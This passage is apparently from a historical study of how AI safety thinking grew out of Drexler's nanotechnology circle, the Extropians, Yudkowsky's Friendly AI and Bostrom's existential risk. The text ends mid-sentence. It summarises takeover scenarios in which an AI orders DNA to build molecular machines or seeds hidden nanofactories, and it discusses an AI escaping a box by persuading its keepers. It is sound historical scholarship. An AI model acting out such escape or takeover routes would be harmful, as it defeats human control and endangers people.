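Drexler came to nanotechnology through space engineering. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, his work on the ultrathin metal films of solar sails led him to think about new ways of making things. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would put molecules together in almost any stable arrangement. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword and suggested that people might one day use trillions of such tiny parts to build intelligent machines.

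An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in a thousand seconds, in a bottle of suitable chemicals. The number of assemblers would double every thousand seconds, reaching about 69 billion after ten hours. If the chemicals lasted, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The chemicals in a bottle would run out, but Drexler worried about a replicator that could feed on living things. A paper on the Foresight Institute's website quotes his warning that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem.

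Drexler worried at least as much about deliberate use. Assemblers could make weapons as quickly as they made more assemblers, so the first state to have them might build a decisive military force before its rivals could respond. A country that gave up the technology would only leave this advantage to someone else. *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, Foresight International's review of the book, summarises his conclusion that nobody can slow the pace of change, so people have to improve their foresight. He wanted cooperating democracies to keep the lead and use it to build defences first.

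He proposed two main kinds of protection. The first was a sealed laboratory where researchers could experiment with assemblers without releasing them. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why this should be easy at such a small scale. A few cubic microns would be a large workspace, and a wall one centimetre thick would be ten thousand times the width of a one-micron device. For a person, a wall in that proportion would be kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity could also incinerate everything inside. Researchers could then try out ideas without asking a committee for permission.

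His other proposal was active shields, automatic defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as an immune system hunts down bacteria. This plan was weaker, because a shield able to find and destroy replicators anywhere would itself be a powerful machine released into the world, and its makers would have to trust it more than anything they kept in the laboratory. *The Superswarm Option* (Nanotechnology Now, 2004) calls the idea "seemingly suicidal" but concedes that a better one is hard to think of. It adds that the surest way to survive would be to leave for other worlds.

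Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to work on these problems. The institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes its aim as securing the benefits of the new technologies while avoiding careless or malicious misuse and unintended consequences. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle trace safeguards for molecular replicators back to Drexler's book in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In 1999, a Foresight workshop turned such proposals into guidelines. Under them, developers were not to build replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. They were also to discourage designs that could evolve, and to encrypt a machine's instructions so that a copying error would scramble them. A machine built this way cannot easily become the one Drexler feared. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the state seeking a decisive military force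 was the least likely to follow them.

In a 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud argued that assemblers would destabilise the military balance and that the world would ultimately need an integrated system of international security, which he accepted would take unprecedented cooperation. The circle therefore included people who thought the remedy was political, although its most characteristic proposals were designs for machines and laboratories.

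Others thought the whole subject had become a faith. One of the harsher early critiques appeared in 1990 in Whole Earth Review, a descendant of Brand's Catalog. It called a group of MIT students the forerunners of "today's cult of Nanotechnology". Brand was more sympathetic, and a year later he wrote the foreword to a popular book by Drexler and two colleagues.

### Joy's proposal and Drexler's retreat

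In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave the worry its largest audience in a *Wired* article called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had read Drexler in the 1980s and had spoken at the first Foresight conference. He wrote that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves and because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large installations. He thought the only realistic answer was relinquishment, meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also rejected active shields, which he thought might attack the biosphere they were supposed to protect.

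The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government and would drive the research underground, where responsible people could not monitor it. He accepted narrower prohibitions of the kind in the Foresight guidelines. Freitas took a similar position. Replicators would give off heat as they worked, and he calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. A faster swarm would be easier to detect. That left time for a defence, but he also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life from nonbiological material. Joy and his critics in Drexler's circle therefore disagreed mainly about how much to forbid.

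John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research centre, and Paul Duguid criticized how both sides made predictions. They complained that Joy extrapolated the technology in a straight line and ignored the society around it. Genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable until the public objected. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which a technology meets no resistance, though it gives little reassurance about a weapon that a state builds in secret.

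Four years later Drexler gave up the scenario that had made him famous. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-standing replicators. Machines fixed in place inside a desktop factory could do the work, and they could no more become runaway replicators than a lathe could. Phys.org's report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented this as an admission. Drexler and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but they saw little reason for anyone to build them and considered an arms race the greater danger.

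Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, maintains that he was misread from the start. He had written in 1986 that sensible replicators would need specially prepared materials and would be "useful but harmless", and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced them with factories. But by then films and games had taken up the idea of replicators as tiny monsters. Drexler blames these portrayals for leading the organisers of America's nanotechnology programme to exclude his ideas entirely. He has a stake in this account, and scientists also had technical doubts. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 2006 that the performance of the systems he proposed could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. He later conceded to Open Philanthropy (2015), a foundation that became a major funder of AI safety, that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative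 standard of proof than *Nanosystems*.

Drexler first imagined a general-purpose machine that was inherently dangerous, then concluded that a safer design would do the same job better. He has since made a similar argument about AI, which he thinks could take the form of many limited services. Nanotechnology cannot show whether AI developers will find the safer design more useful, since nobody has built either of Drexler's machines.

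### From replicators to AI

Bostrom brought existential risk to this circle before he published his paper on it in 2002. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on Foresight's website, he described the paper as an expanded version of a talk at a recent Foresight gathering. He added that it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, and he wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. He evidently thought the idea suited the institute. The note is good evidence of contact, though it doesn't establish that he got the idea there.

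Nanotechnology reappears in writing on AI as the weapon a hostile machine would use. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines. In one takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, hidden nanofactories all over the world produce poison gas or tiny robots at the same time. Both men knew Drexler's work, and they could have chosen a more familiar weapon, such as missiles. Nanotechnology is a peculiar enough choice to be strong evidence of borrowing.

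*Superintelligence* also discusses the advantage of building first, and whether one project could get so far ahead of the others that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage". The reasoning is close to Drexler's, since in both cases the leader can use the technology to produce more of it, so a small lead may grow into a large one. But Drexler's replicators multiply by copying themselves, while Good's machines have to make discoveries, which may get harder.

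AI safety writers also took up the sealed laboratory. Their version, usually called boxing, is to run an AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world. This suits AI much less well than replicators, because a replicator has to get through the wall, while an AI is useful only if it can send out answers, and it may use them to persuade the reader to let it out. It could also get out without persuading anyone to release it, if its owners act on a design they do not understand. Drexler's plan to build shields before weapons has fared better. Bostrom generalised it into the advice to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones.

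The politics of nanotechnology carried over less easily. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) treats nanotechnology and superintelligence as distinct visions of the future, each with its own kind of liberalism. The nanotechnology vision relies on the market to organize scattered knowledge, while the superintelligence vision relies on rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term. On this reading, AI safety writers could adopt Drexler's account of the dangers and precautions while expecting a rather different world afterward.

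### Two weaker links

Brand co-founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996 to encourage people to think in terms of ten thousand years, and its best-known project is a clock designed to run that long. There is little evidence that the foundation's work gave rise to longtermism, although both ask people to care about the distant future, their audiences have overlapped, and Brand moved in the same Californian circles as Drexler. Longtermists argue from the enormous number of people who may yet live and the value of their lives, an argument they took mainly from moral philosophers. The clock is a cultural project that does not depend on such a calculation.

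The link between the human-potential movement and rationalist training is slightly better supported. The movement offered intense self-improvement courses, and some people have compared them to the residential workshops run by the rationalists' Center for Applied Rationality, founded in 2012. Turner records that Engelbart and members of his group attended sessions of est, the best known of the movement's courses, in 1972. But they were designing office computers, and nothing connects their attendance with the workshops forty years later. The Center mostly taught lessons from the psychology of judgement. It also borrowed Focusing, a technique for attending to bodily feelings that the psychologist Eugene Gendlin developed alongside the human-potential movement, but this technique concerns how people examine their own minds and has no obvious bearing on what they think is dangerous about AI.

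### The four tests applied

There is strong evidence of contact at every step from O'Neill to Bostrom. The evidence of contact with Brand is also good, since Drexler wrote to him and Brand later recommended Drexler's work. But Brand mostly publicised people who had already formed their views.

Borrowing is also well supported by unusual details, though shared words can mislead. The molecular weapons in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios are good evidence because Drexler's books are their known source. The term "artificial general intelligence", now the usual name for AI with the full range of human abilities, is weaker evidence that the field took its vocabulary from Foresight. Its earliest known use is in Gubrud's 1997 paper, but it spread only after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel arrived at it separately a few years later.

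AI safety researchers still work on containment and argue about what a leading developer should do with its lead, though nanotechnology, which inspired these concerns, has become a minor topic. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed, it found little explicit academic attention to the subject and was highly uncertain whether speeding up progress would do more good than harm.

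Drexler made less difference to the field than this record of borrowing might suggest, because someone thinking about dangerous AI could have found each of his main ideas elsewhere. Physicists had raced to build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first. Biologists had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on containment for genetically altered organisms before any had caused harm. Freitas and Merkle find writers worrying about self-replicating machines in every decade from the 1910s. An institute like Foresight was harder to find. People there treated the dangers of a machine that did not yet exist as an engineering problem, and they welcomed Bostrom, then a young philosopher with a list of ways the world might end. Without Foresight, he would probably still have written the paper, but he would have had fewer colleagues ready to work on it.

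The counterculture itself had less influence. It helped make Californian technologists receptive to grand plans by small groups, but O'Neill was a physicist and Drexler an engineer, and several of the counterculture's best writers opposed space colonies.

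## Libertarian techno-optimism and the turn to Friendly AI

In the 1990s *Wired*, a magazine that Brand's circle had helped start, told its readers that computers and free markets would together liberate them. The English media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron found this pairing odd. In their 1995 *Mute* magazine essay *The Californian Ideology*, they argued that Silicon Valley had combined left-wing and right-wing beliefs into a hopeful technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society regardless of what people decide.

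*Notes on “The Californian Ideology”* (2020) uses the term "electronic agora" for the place the hippies had wanted, where everyone could speak freely, and "electronic marketplace" for the one the right wanted, where everyone could trade freely. Anyone who believed that the network would provide both didn't have to choose between them. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, likewise describe a belief system whose parts contradict each other but are all appealing.

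Barbrook and Cameron complained that this story left out the government money that built much of the computer industry and the people whom the new freedom excluded. Thomas Jefferson, the ideology's model of a self-reliant citizen, had owned slaves. Their essay was a polemic, and in Schneider's (2023) interview *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Barbrook discussed its debt to Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. The essay describes the mood of an industry, and the Extropians had already turned a similar mood into a doctrine.

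### The Extropians

When The Observer (1995) visited the Extropians, they had crammed into an apartment in Culver City, near Los Angeles. They were programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, led by Max More, a pony-tailed thirty-year-old from Bristol. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in things like intelligence, energy and opportunity.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five principles. Four concern expansion, self-transformation, optimism and technology. The fifth, spontaneous order, is political and comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, when a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without hearing about the mine. A planner would first have to collect that knowledge from thousands of people. More concluded that no group of experts could understand and control an economy,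 because prices contain more information "than any person or organization could ever gather".

More had already applied this to dangerous technology. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) starts from the premise that transhumanists seek powerful technologies that will change society enormously, so they ought to think about what should constrain those technologies. More's answer was spontaneous order, so the Extropians' approach to making radical technology safe was to keep anyone from being in charge of it.

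More was strongly hostile to the state, and listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems that humanity was leaving behind. Some Extropians would have kept a minimal state to manage money and policing. According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism*, most wanted private contracts to replace even those functions, along with national defence.

Existing governments were unlikely to cooperate, so the Extropians planned to leave. Tom Bell, who had founded the magazine with More, proposed a community called Extropia in international waters, which he described as "the last free place on Earth". More thought states would probably continue to control Earth, so he looked to settlements in space. Others hoped that cyberspace would be beyond the reach of governments. The communes had also tried to escape politics, but they had not planned free-trade zones and offshore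 banks as Bell did. In *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), More replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", which did not require abolishing the state.

The Extropians' mailing list mattered more to AI safety than their plans for the sea. Its contributors included Bostrom; Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford; the economist Robin Hanson; and Wei Dai, a programmer who later contributed to the rationalists' work on decision theory. Posts began to appear in a public archive in 1996, the year Yudkowsky, still a teenager, began announcing on the list that human history would end.

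### Yudkowsky's change of mind

His goal was the singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the word in *Technological Singularity* for the change that would follow when technology created minds greater than human ones. A version of the essay appeared in *Whole Earth Review*.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky explained the idea in a letter to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. *Nanotechnology* (1996) assumes that computers double in speed every 18 months because researchers need 18 months of thinking to achieve each doubling. Once computers do the research, each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... months adds up to 36, so computing power "goes to infinity" three years after machines match human researchers. Yudkowsky put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the time at 10¹². That gap is about 17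 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the final three years gives his date of about 2025.

Good's argument had left open whether the gains from self-improvement would shrink. In his sum, Yudkowsky avoids the question by assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and that factories and experiments speed up as much as thinking does. He told the stranger that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood.

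He wanted the singularity to come sooner. *Sites* (1996), a post from ten days earlier, announces his essay "Staring into the Singularity" and gives the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

By September 1998 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that ethical superintelligences would preserve humanity. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) recalls that he used to feel sure that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical and would therefore upgrade people to join them. He still thought they would be ethical, but no longer thought that this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". Yet he asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, and wrote that his dedication hardly changed whether he put such probabilities at 0 or 90 per cent. The following August he reassured another subscriber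 that, with the right code and a nanotechnology laboratory on the internet, everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic". His signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians".

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before nanotechnology arrived. Yudkowsky accepted Drexler's warnings and thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to exterminate humanity. He wanted open-source programmers and no interference from politicians. If governments tried to regulate AI, the project should oppose the rules or evade them, and he considered moving it to Australia or China. He hoped Silicon Valley's millionaires would fund an institute, as Peter Thiel later did. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000.

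Less than a year later, the Singularity Institute was describing a different task, designing a superintelligence to be benevolent. In April 2001 it invited "the academic and futurist communities" to comment on a draft about what Yudkowsky then called Friendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) explains the term as an AI that is "nice rather than hostile". The full treatment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared that June with an endorsement from Drexler. It treats benevolence as something designers have to build in.

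In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked", which led him to think that he could make a Friendly AI just by creating a powerful self-improving process and leaving it to run. The problem was so uncomfortable that he did not acknowledge it until he was twenty. He then asked what would happen if the programmers got the AI's goals wrong on the first try.

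The dated posts complicate this account a little. He turned twenty in September 1999, but he had accepted a year earlier that superintelligence might kill everyone. In 1998 he did not yet believe that a programmer's choices could determine the outcome, so the danger gave him no reason to change course. His reversal was also limited. In 2001 he still wanted a small private group to build superintelligence, and he saw no good reason why a truly Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed" towards it.

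### One system to keep the peace

*Creating Friendly AI* breaks with More's politics on the point where the Extropians had been most confident. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* imagines uploaded people living in many independent communities, each with its own computing system, which is close to what More wanted in space. Yudkowsky doubted that such a world would last. He compared the creation of new superintelligences to turning over cards in a deck. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and it would consume everyone who lacked a perfect defence. If each of a hundred superintelligences had an independent 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Perfect defences would not solve the problem either, because then nobody could rescue people whose own community's rulers tortured them.

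He therefore thought that a Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for the whole solar system. It would offer each person a six-billionth of the solar system to use as they liked. Someone who tried to turn their matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an error message. The Sysop looks like the minimal state that some Extropians accepted, since it would protect property, prevent coercion and otherwise leave people alone, but nobody could ever overthrow it.

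The card argument also applies to the Sysop. A single system is one draw from the same deck, and if that draw is bad, no rivals remain to resist it. Yudkowsky's case holds only if careful designers can make the first superintelligence much safer than the later ones would have been. He acknowledged the uncertainty and said the Friendly AI would choose a Sysop only if the facts favoured one.

He kept his distrust of government. He argued that the most advanced AI projects would have the cleverest researchers, so a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it would impose its mistakes on all the others. This argument assumes that the cleverest people are also the most careful, although he complained elsewhere in the work that few of them had thought about the problem.

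His argument against Joy's proposal to give up the technology was better. Suppose one policy offers a 5 per cent chance of avoiding existential risk altogether and a 95 per cent chance of facing a risk of 90 per cent. Another accepts a definite risk of 20 per cent. The first carries an 85.5 per cent chance of disaster, though it may sound more responsible because it aims at complete safety. The numbers were invented, so the example doesn't show that giving up the technology would fail, but it explains why someone who expects that to fail might prefer to build it.

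### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone still had to decide what goals a Friendly AI should have. Yudkowsky refused to give it a list of moral principles, because the list would omit most of what people care about. An AI told to protect people from harm might do so by restricting their liberty. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the machine work out what humanity would want.

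The simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is really in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but if he knew the facts he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The full procedure extends the same reasoning to everyone alive:

1. The machine builds a model of each person, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, the murder does not count as his volition.
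3. It judges how far to trust each estimate. A volition may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so remote from the person's present views that they could not understand it ("distance").
4. It looks for coherence, meaning wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent.
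5. It acts on the coherent wishes, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.
6. If people would want a different procedure, or no such machine at all, it rewrites or replaces itself.

If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine is supposed to stop safely. Yudkowsky revised the scheme before publishing it. He came to think the rules in the fourth and fifth steps might make the procedure too hard to change, so perhaps they did not belong in the starting version.

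Its political theory begins with equality. He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To defend this, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same job. He would not listen if they told him to obey the Qur'an. The best advice they can give is to include everyone and look beyond his present opinions, so they should follow that advice themselves. This resembles John Rawls's method of choosing fair rules by imagining that people do not know their own place in society.

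Yudkowsky left out any bill of rights. A correspondent, who decided during the exchange that he was "a pure libertarian", objected that a majority could then coerce the rest. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. But he replied that if the programmers wrote the rights, they would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He also argued that humanity could later move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but he was no longer sure of that view.

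The programmers were to be able to stop the AI but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. If the Judge rejected it, the programmers could try another starting procedure, up to three in total. Choosing among three options would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

The scheme resembles an older idea, Rousseau's general will, which holds that a people has a true common interest that may differ from what its members say they want. Rousseau's idea has a similar weakness, since somebody must declare what the general will is, and citizens who disagree have no way to check. Yudkowsky saw the danger of letting humans make such claims, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thought a superintelligence could extrapolate far more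 reliably. But people would have to trust the programmers about that before the machine had done anything, and nobody had asked the public whether it wanted the project.

He also discouraged discussion of what the machine would decide, because he thought it distracted people from the technical work. On SL4, a mailing list he had started, people could raise technical objections for free but had to donate to the Singularity Institute to argue about the machine's decisions. Ten dollars bought 48 hours, and a thousand dollars bought a pass until the singularity. The charge applied to the kind of argument people usually use to settle who should hold power.

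### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson had stayed closer to Hayek, and he and Yudkowsky had been arguing since the Extropian days. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson's introduction to a 1998 exchange, says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge and 13 did. Two weeks of open debate on the Extropians' list followed. Hanson pointed out that growth had accelerated for a hundred thousand years even though brains had not become faster, and that it had not changed much in the past century even though computers had become vastly faster. Yudkowsky answered that once technology improves intelligence, it creates positive feedback, which tends to run to "unreasonable" extremes.

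Ten years later Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a long series of blog posts. They disagreed about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". Hanson thought that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks or months, but he disputed that one project could do this alone.

Hanson argued that intelligence consists mostly of many small, useful pieces of knowledge, which people and firms discover in different places and then trade or copy. A project that refused to share would have to reproduce on its own what everyone else was discovering together. He therefore expected many AI systems to improve alongside one another, as firms do. This applies Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to machines.

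Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights mattered more. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and similar in design, but humans went to the Moon. An AI that could rewrite its own design would use each gain to make the next, and its discoveries might be useless to rivals with different designs. He later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was the returns on reinvesting intelligence in itself. As with Good's explosion, the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink.

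Hanson's view would gain support if several developers stayed close in capability for years, copied one another's methods and depended on outside suppliers for their progress. Yudkowsky's would gain support if one project went from ordinary performance to an overwhelming lead within days or weeks, mainly through work done by its own AI. Fast progress alone would not settle the disagreement, because both men expected it. The answer matters greatly for policy because law, trade and competition have time to influence the machines if Hanson is right, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the goals of the first successful project may be the only ones that count.

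### The optimists who stayed

Other people kept the 1996 slogan. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it, he uses Hayek's argument against central planning, lists existential risk among the ideas that hold technology back, and describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, as a form of murder. That charge is serious if AI would save those lives. But it doesn't account for the lives a badly designed AI might end, so it cannot show on its own that delay is wrong.

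The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes Hayek, the economists David Friedman and Julian Simon, and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. More's 1996 Extropian reading list had recommended Friedman, Simon and *Atlas Shrugged*. Andreessen could have chosen them without reading More, since all three were standard libertarian reading, but the two men were clearly drawing on the same sources.

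Andreessen also honours Beff Jezos in his list. This is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose name is a joke on effective altruism. Verdon and his allies argue that physics favours the spread of intelligence that uses ever more energy, and that people should help it spread. They fear that a few companies or governments will control AI, so they want many competing developers and openly published models. In 1991, More had recommended much the same protection. Some in Verdon's movement are also as calm about machines succeeding humanity as Yudkowsky was in 1998.

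AI safety and its most hostile opponents therefore come partly from the same tradition. "Californian libertarianism" cannot explain the field's fears on its own, because other readers of the same books and arguments came away without those fears. Both camps agree that machines will surpass people and that little else matters as much. The tradition may explain that agreement better than either camp's conclusion about the danger.

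### The four tests applied

This contact is among the best documented in this history because the mailing list's posts carry names and dates. Yudkowsky says he got the idea of the singularity from a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, rather than from the list, and knew at once how he would spend his life. The list gave him readers and a persistent opponent, Hanson.

The evidence for borrowing is mixed. Yudkowsky's Sysop guarantees property and forbids coercion, as a libertarian would wish, and his early strategy depended on private money and on keeping governments away. But unlike Hanson, he rejected spontaneous order, the Extropians' most distinctive political idea, at least for superintelligence.

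No AI company uses anything like coherent extrapolated volition, but the field still holds that a machine will not be benevolent unless somebody makes it so, and still asks whose wishes it should serve. The hostility to government has weakened. Yudkowsky and colleagues still doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty, whereas much of the field now asks for regulation.

By the test of difference, the Extropians seem to have mattered more to the plan for building Friendly AI than to the idea itself. Good had said in 1959 that intelligent machines should have the aim of serving people, so somebody would very probably have reached the idea without the Extropians. But a field founded by nuclear inspectors or trade unionists would hardly have started with a small private institute that meant to build a benevolent superintelligence before any government could interfere.

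## Transhumanism and the definition of existential risk

While Yudkowsky was working out how to make a superintelligence benevolent, Bostrom studied what people would lose if such a project failed. He concluded that humanity could lose its entire potential, even if no one died. His conclusion depends on a view of that potential that transhumanists had been developing since the 1920s.

### From socialist biology to the World Transhumanist Association

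Bell and Taillandier begin their history of transhumanism in Britain after the First World War, with two scientists who thought that capitalism had to end before people could remake themselves. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued in *Daedalus* (1924) that humanity should take control of its evolution. Three years later he imagined humanity's descendants on Venus looking back over forty million years. By the year five million, people on Earth live for three thousand years without illness and devote themselves to friendship, music and art. Their demand for energy is making the planet unstable, but most do nothing about it, and only the descendants of the few who leave for Venus survive.

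J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, went further in 1929. He expected people to begin life in an artificial womb and spend 60 to 120 years on dancing, poetry and lovemaking before exchanging their organs for mechanical parts. Their brains would then join into a nearly immortal "multiple individual". Most people would move to hollowed-out asteroids, and those who stayed behind might live in a human zoo, managed so well that they would not realise they were in one. Both men favoured some form of eugenics, and critics have held this against their successors.

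Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a liberal and the first head of UNESCO, and he rejected Soviet planning. He thought there were firm limits to what human biology could achieve and that humanity's future lay on Earth. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who renamed himself FM-2030, disagreed on both points. He wanted immortality and settlements in space, and expected computer networks to make governments unnecessary by letting everyone govern directly. Libertarians liked his first manifesto, but after his second, one of them complained of his "outdated socialist economic views".

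By the time More founded the Extropians, transhumanism had moved from socialism to liberalism, from Britain to the United States, and from breeding and genetics towards computers. Bell and Taillandier find that its leading writers still agreed that changing human nature would achieve more than changing institutions, and that an enlightened minority would lead the change. Most of them also expected humanity's descendants to live in space.

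Bostrom took part in the Extropians' mailing list, but he and others wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously, which was difficult while it looked like a branch of Californian libertarianism. The World Transhumanist Association, which he and Pearce founded in 1998, therefore welcomed people of any politics. Bostrom also disagreed with the Extropians about markets. He doubted that the invisible hand would preserve valuable but uncompetitive activities such as play, and he wanted states to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also argued that markets would do too little about threats to human survival, because protecting people far in the future earns nobody much money today. Bostrom could therefore ask governments to control dangerous technology, whereas More had wanted nobody to be in charge of it.

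### Bostrom's definition

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

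Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, however terrible. He wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, though extremely horrible.

He divided existential disasters into four classes and took some of their names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

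| Class | What happens | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | A stable world government ends technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | A human mind copied onto a computer makes itself vastly cleverer and stops anyone else from following |
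| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what was valuable | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on hobbies |

Bostrom used "posthuman society" to mean a society of highly enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities. Three of the four classes refer to posthumanity. The bang doesn't, but his example of a superintelligence that kills everyone fits that class badly, because the superintelligence is itself intelligent life from Earth. On a strict reading, the disaster in that case is the loss of potential.

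Bostrom's reasons for regarding failure to reach a posthuman future as a catastrophe are clearest in his category of the crunch. He thought the best lives open to humanity's descendants required abilities far beyond those of present humans, so people who could never reach such lives would lose most of what was possible, even if they were content. If the transition simply proved too difficult, through no one's fault, that would also be a crunch, which he called "technological arrest". By his definition, giving up technology would therefore guarantee an existential disaster.

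Bostrom noticed that this reasoning could go further. If a desirable future has to include many of the people alive today, a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them, and the 150,000 deaths every day would be part of a disaster already under way. He left open whether to accept that premise.

Bostrom worried much more about bangs than crunches, which he considered far less probable. He put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more. His rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of avoiding one. He thought the rule could, in an extreme case, justify a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology. He also wanted superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with the others.

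### A peaceful world that counts as a catastrophe

Suppose that in 2100 the world's governments ban superintelligence and human enhancement, and enforce the ban so well that nobody can ever lift it. Ten billion people live in peace and good health, usually to about ninety, and their descendants do the same for hundreds of millions of years.

If a catastrophe is defined by extinction or the number of deaths, this scenario contains none, at least until the ageing Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Under Bostrom's classification, an existential catastrophe happened on the day the ban became permanent, although nobody suffered from it. A war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

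People can accept Bostrom's one-sentence definition of existential risk and still disagree about what humanity's potential consists of. The definition doesn't mention posthumanity, so someone who thinks ordinary human life is the best kind could accept it and say that a ban on becoming posthuman would protect humanity's potential. Bostrom introduces posthumanity when he divides existential risks into four classes. Later writers could therefore keep the definition without the transhumanism.

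### The cost of delay

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are lost while space remains unsettled:

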